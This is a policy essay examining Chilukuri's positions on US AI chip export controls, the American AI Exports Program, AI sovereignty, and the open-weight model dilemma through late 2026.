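The update changed how the government decides which chips to restrict. Under the 2022 rules, the decision depended on how well a chip could exchange data with others, and companies could get around this by combining a larger number of weaker chips. The new test was "performance density", the amount of useful AI computation per unit of silicon area. Tim Fist, one of Chilukuri's colleagues, thought the method was reasonable but that companies might get around it too. The formula counts all the logic on a chip, so a designer could lower the score by adding silicon that does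 nothing for AI.

Chilukuri wrote that, whatever its export rules, the United States "cannot stop China from developing or accessing advanced chips", just as it failed to keep North Korea, a poor and isolated country, from building a nuclear weapon. Chilukuri argued that China will find a way to get the chips as long as its leaders consider them essential to the economy and national security. The remaining questions are how long the United States can slow China down and whether it can keep a permanent lead.

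The North Korean comparison is memorable but inexact. A handful of nuclear weapons can deter an attack, so North Korea got much of what it wanted once it had a working bomb. AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips, and better ones every year or two. China could design an excellent chip and still be far behind because it couldn't make enough of them. The comparison helps show that a total ban will eventually fail, but it is little help in estimating how long the delay might last or what it would be worth.

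Chilukuri also argues that Washington has to close new loopholes and keep up with chip design without escalating so far that the harm to American consumers, businesses and allies outweighs the benefits. Chilukuri doesn't explain how to measure the harm or the benefits, which is forgivable in a few paragraphs written for the day of the announcement. But this makes the position hard to test, because supporters of looser rules and supporters of tighter ones could both accept it.

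### The agenda at home

In the second half of the statement, Chilukuri called export controls "necessary but insufficient". He wanted Washington to give at least as much attention to the American chip and AI industry: faster construction of advanced chip factories, immigration reform to attract data scientists and electrical engineers, and a balance between regulation, innovation and consumer protection. He also suggested support for chip research and design, which he said the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had "largely omitted". That criticism is more accurate for design than for research, because the act set aside about $11 billion for semiconductor research and development.

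Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, puts less weight on talent. He told the House committee on China that the binding constraint in the AI race is computing power, rather than talent, data or money. The two positions are closer than they sound, because computing power also depends on people who can design chips and run factories.

Chilukuri returned to domestic policy in a TIME article with two CNAS colleagues, *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy* (Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri, 2025). They urged the new administration to clear regulatory obstacles to data centers and power plants, and to work with companies on security standards that match the risks. More recently, in *An AI Compromise Democrats and Republicans Can Embrace*, Chilukuri wrote about the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which deals partly with energy, calling the bill "no silver bullet".

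Chilukuri also takes one of his clearer positions on AI safety in the TIME article. The AI Safety Institute was a Commerce Department body, set up under President Biden, that tested advanced models. Chilukuri and his two co-authors advised Trump to focus its staff on the capabilities and risks that matter most for national security rather than gut it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger security focus. This was close to their proposal, but others had suggested similar changes, and there is no sign that the article led to the decision.

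### Have the controls slowed China?

Three years after the statement, Chinese AI models are not far behind American ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A gap of a few months is small after four years of controls, but the estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

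It is also unclear how well the United States has kept its chips from Chinese developers. David Feith (2026), a former White House official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. Good Chinese models could therefore mean that controls don't work, or that the government hasn't enforced them properly. The first reading supports Chilukuri's pessimism about stopping China, while the second suggests that Washington could have delayed China more than it did.

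Chilukuri's statement described closing loopholes as ongoing work. One loophole, already well known in 2023, let Chinese companies use American chips in data centers outside China without importing them. Emily Kilcrease, who directs CNAS's economic security program, listed cloud access among the unresolved problems in the same set of reactions as Chilukuri's. The government was slow to address it. According to CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*, the Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access on November 16, 2026, more than three years later.

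### Tighter or looser?

Feith asked the senators for a clearer strategy, stronger rules and tighter enforcement, and pointed to a package of export control bills already before Congress. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security, by contrast, argues that controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and developers on every continent spread new techniques too widely. It suggests asking instead whether the United States will remain the main platform for the world's AI.

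Chilukuri is somewhere between them. In the 2023 statement, Chilukuri hoped for little more than time, and has since spent years on the question of whose platform the world will use. But Chilukuri still calls slowing China necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is "unlikely to lead to success".

Other critics think controls backfire by pushing China to build its own chips and foreign companies to remove American parts from their products. Paul Scharre raised the concern about foreign companies in 2023, and Sam Howell, another CNAS researcher, warned that technology restrictions could be counterproductive. Critics who worry about Chinese chips assume that Beijing would otherwise be content to keep buying American ones. But according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, China has "simultaneously approved and throttled" imports of the American chips that Congress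 is arguing about. Beijing seems to want its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there, so looser rules might not keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

Much of the debate in Washington has been about two Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules, with less computing power than its best products. The H200 is much more powerful, and President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Chilukuri's 2023 test could support either side, because the sales bring revenue to an American company but also shorten the delay that the controls are meant to create. The TIME article suggests opposition to the sales, since it says advanced AI should serve American security and not "uplift the capabilities of adversaries". That is an inference from a general principle, and Chilukuri may judge a particular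 chip differently.

Other CNAS publications don't necessarily reflect Chilukuri's position, because other people wrote them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) thanks Chilukuri and Scharre for feedback. Michelle Nie Duncan wrote CNAS's guide to the remote access rule.

The politics changed in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Chilukuri told the press that the resignation was "inevitable" and that he expected a difficult period for Nvidia, but said it still had the best chips in the world. But Bangura (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs* that by November 30 Nvidia had already reinstated Huang and was expanding its export control compliance.

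Kilcrease and Chilukuri called the scandal a "wake-up call for Congress" in the title of a joint article. By then, Bond and Lucas (2026), in *Why the Nvidia scandal is a national security issue*, had reported intense scrutiny of how the Trump administration had let top American chips reach China. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Congress was considering limits on chip sales in early December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Chilukuri's appeal to Congress matched a good deal of opinion in Washington, including at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, which published Scissors and Wong.

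### Selling AI to countries that want sovereignty

Kilcrease also pointed out in 2023 that controls make it harder for the United States to compete in the rest of the world. The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program is an attempt to compete there. American companies form consortia and apply for federal support to sell bundles of chips, data centers, models and software abroad. Applications opened in April 2026.

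In CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Chilukuri argue that the American AI export program could fail if it ignores other countries' wish for AI sovereignty. The Trump administration has said that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, which in practice means American technology. Scanlon and Chilukuri think this reframing is clever but won't persuade anyone. Honduras speaks of "national ownership" of its AI platform, while Britain's AI minister wants enough strategic leverage to guarantee access. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration calling for "complete independence" from foreign platforms, a standard that no American export could meet.

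Their own proposal has four parts: security, resilience, openness and partnership.

Foreign governments' security concerns are mostly about data. They worry about Chinese hacking, but also that American authorities could demand their data or that an American company could switch off a service. Scanlon and Chilukuri recommend confidential computing, which lets a government train or query a model on sensitive data without exposing it, even to the cloud company. At least two American providers already offered this in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud computing, so the program could cover part of the difference for sensitive work in health, finance and defense.

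This would help with the fear of snooping but do much less about the fear of a "kill switch", because a company that can't read a customer's data can still close the account. A government planning for a serious quarrel with Washington would want more reassurance than Scanlon and Chilukuri's suggestion that these fears may be overblown.

They warn that keeping all data inside a country can make the data less safe. In March 2021, a fire at a Strasbourg data center owned by the French company OVH destroyed the data of thousands of customers, because some of it had no backup elsewhere. In 2026, Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates took down two of Amazon's three data centers in the region and disrupted banking and payments. Amazon normally lets customers back up data in other countries, but Emirati rules on where data must be stored had limited this.

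The Emirati case is good evidence for the argument. The OVH fire is weaker evidence, since a second site elsewhere in France would have saved the data as well as one abroad. From these cases Scanlon and Chilukuri conclude that sovereignty means "continuity under crisis" and not control over physical location. They criticize Washington for redefining sovereignty to suit American companies, but they come close to doing the same. Although their definition is more generous than the administration's, it also favors the large American cloud providers.

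Partnership means giving local companies a real share of the work. The California company MeetKai set up Honduras's sovereign AI infrastructure through Hondutel, the state telecom company, and so gained government access it could hardly have won alone. Scanlon and Chilukuri want the program to favor bids with credible local partners, and they criticize the administration's talk of American "dominance" because it confirms fears of dependence. The Honduras example shows that a local partner can help a company enter a market, but the platform launched only in November 2025, so it is too early to know whether the service will be good.

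The proposal is softer than the Digital Silk Road report that the same two people published in 2025. That report raised the possibility of asking partner countries to remove Chinese-linked infrastructure, but the proposal's four commitments include no such condition.

### The trouble with open weights

Openness is the most difficult of the four, and Scanlon and Chilukuri call it "a genuine dilemma". Many governments prefer open-weight models, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. If American companies offer only closed models, some of these governments will choose cheaper and more flexible Chinese ones. But a company that releases a model's weights gives up much of its commercial control and weakens its safeguards. The risk grows as models get better, especially at hacking.

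They propose selling both closed and open-weight models. Trusted countries would have access to the most advanced models in closed form, and markets that demand openness would get American open-weight models, which perform somewhat worse but allow more local control. The program would promote open-weight models only if they had passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Sovereign AI Index found that the demand exists. The safety half of the answer is less convincing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Hedlin notes that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily. A useful test would therefore have to measure what the model can do without those safeguards, and Scanlon and Chilukuri don't say whether theirs would.

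The tests also wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, since they would only determine which models the US government recommends to its partners. That is a sensible minimum for an export program, but other laws would have to address the larger problem of dangerous releases. The proposal also depends on open models staying some distance behind the frontier, and a lag of four to seven months gives governments and companies little time to prepare defenses before similar capabilities are free to download.

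Hedlin draws a different conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if capable open-weight models will exist anyway, the United States should make developing safer ones a national priority or else leave the field to China. Scanlon and Chilukuri are more cautious and would keep the best American models closed. Their approach would give the United States more control but less influence, and whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on what China does.

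### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, which may make its models harder to get abroad. Chilukuri responded later that month with CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which says the draft signals a "potential shift" in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models and considers the implications for AI sovereignty.

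Beijing's proposed restrictions are still a draft. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover deploying models abroad that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, where the model stays on the company's own servers. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. Qwen and DeepSeek models that governments have already downloaded would keep working.

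If Beijing applied the rules strictly to future models, foreign governments could still rent the best Chinese AI but might lose the ability to run it themselves, which is the main reason many of them wanted it. American open-weight models would face less competition, and the April proposal would appeal more to countries that care about sovereignty. But American companies would have less reason to release good open models, since the threat of losing customers to Chinese ones was a large part of the case for releasing them.
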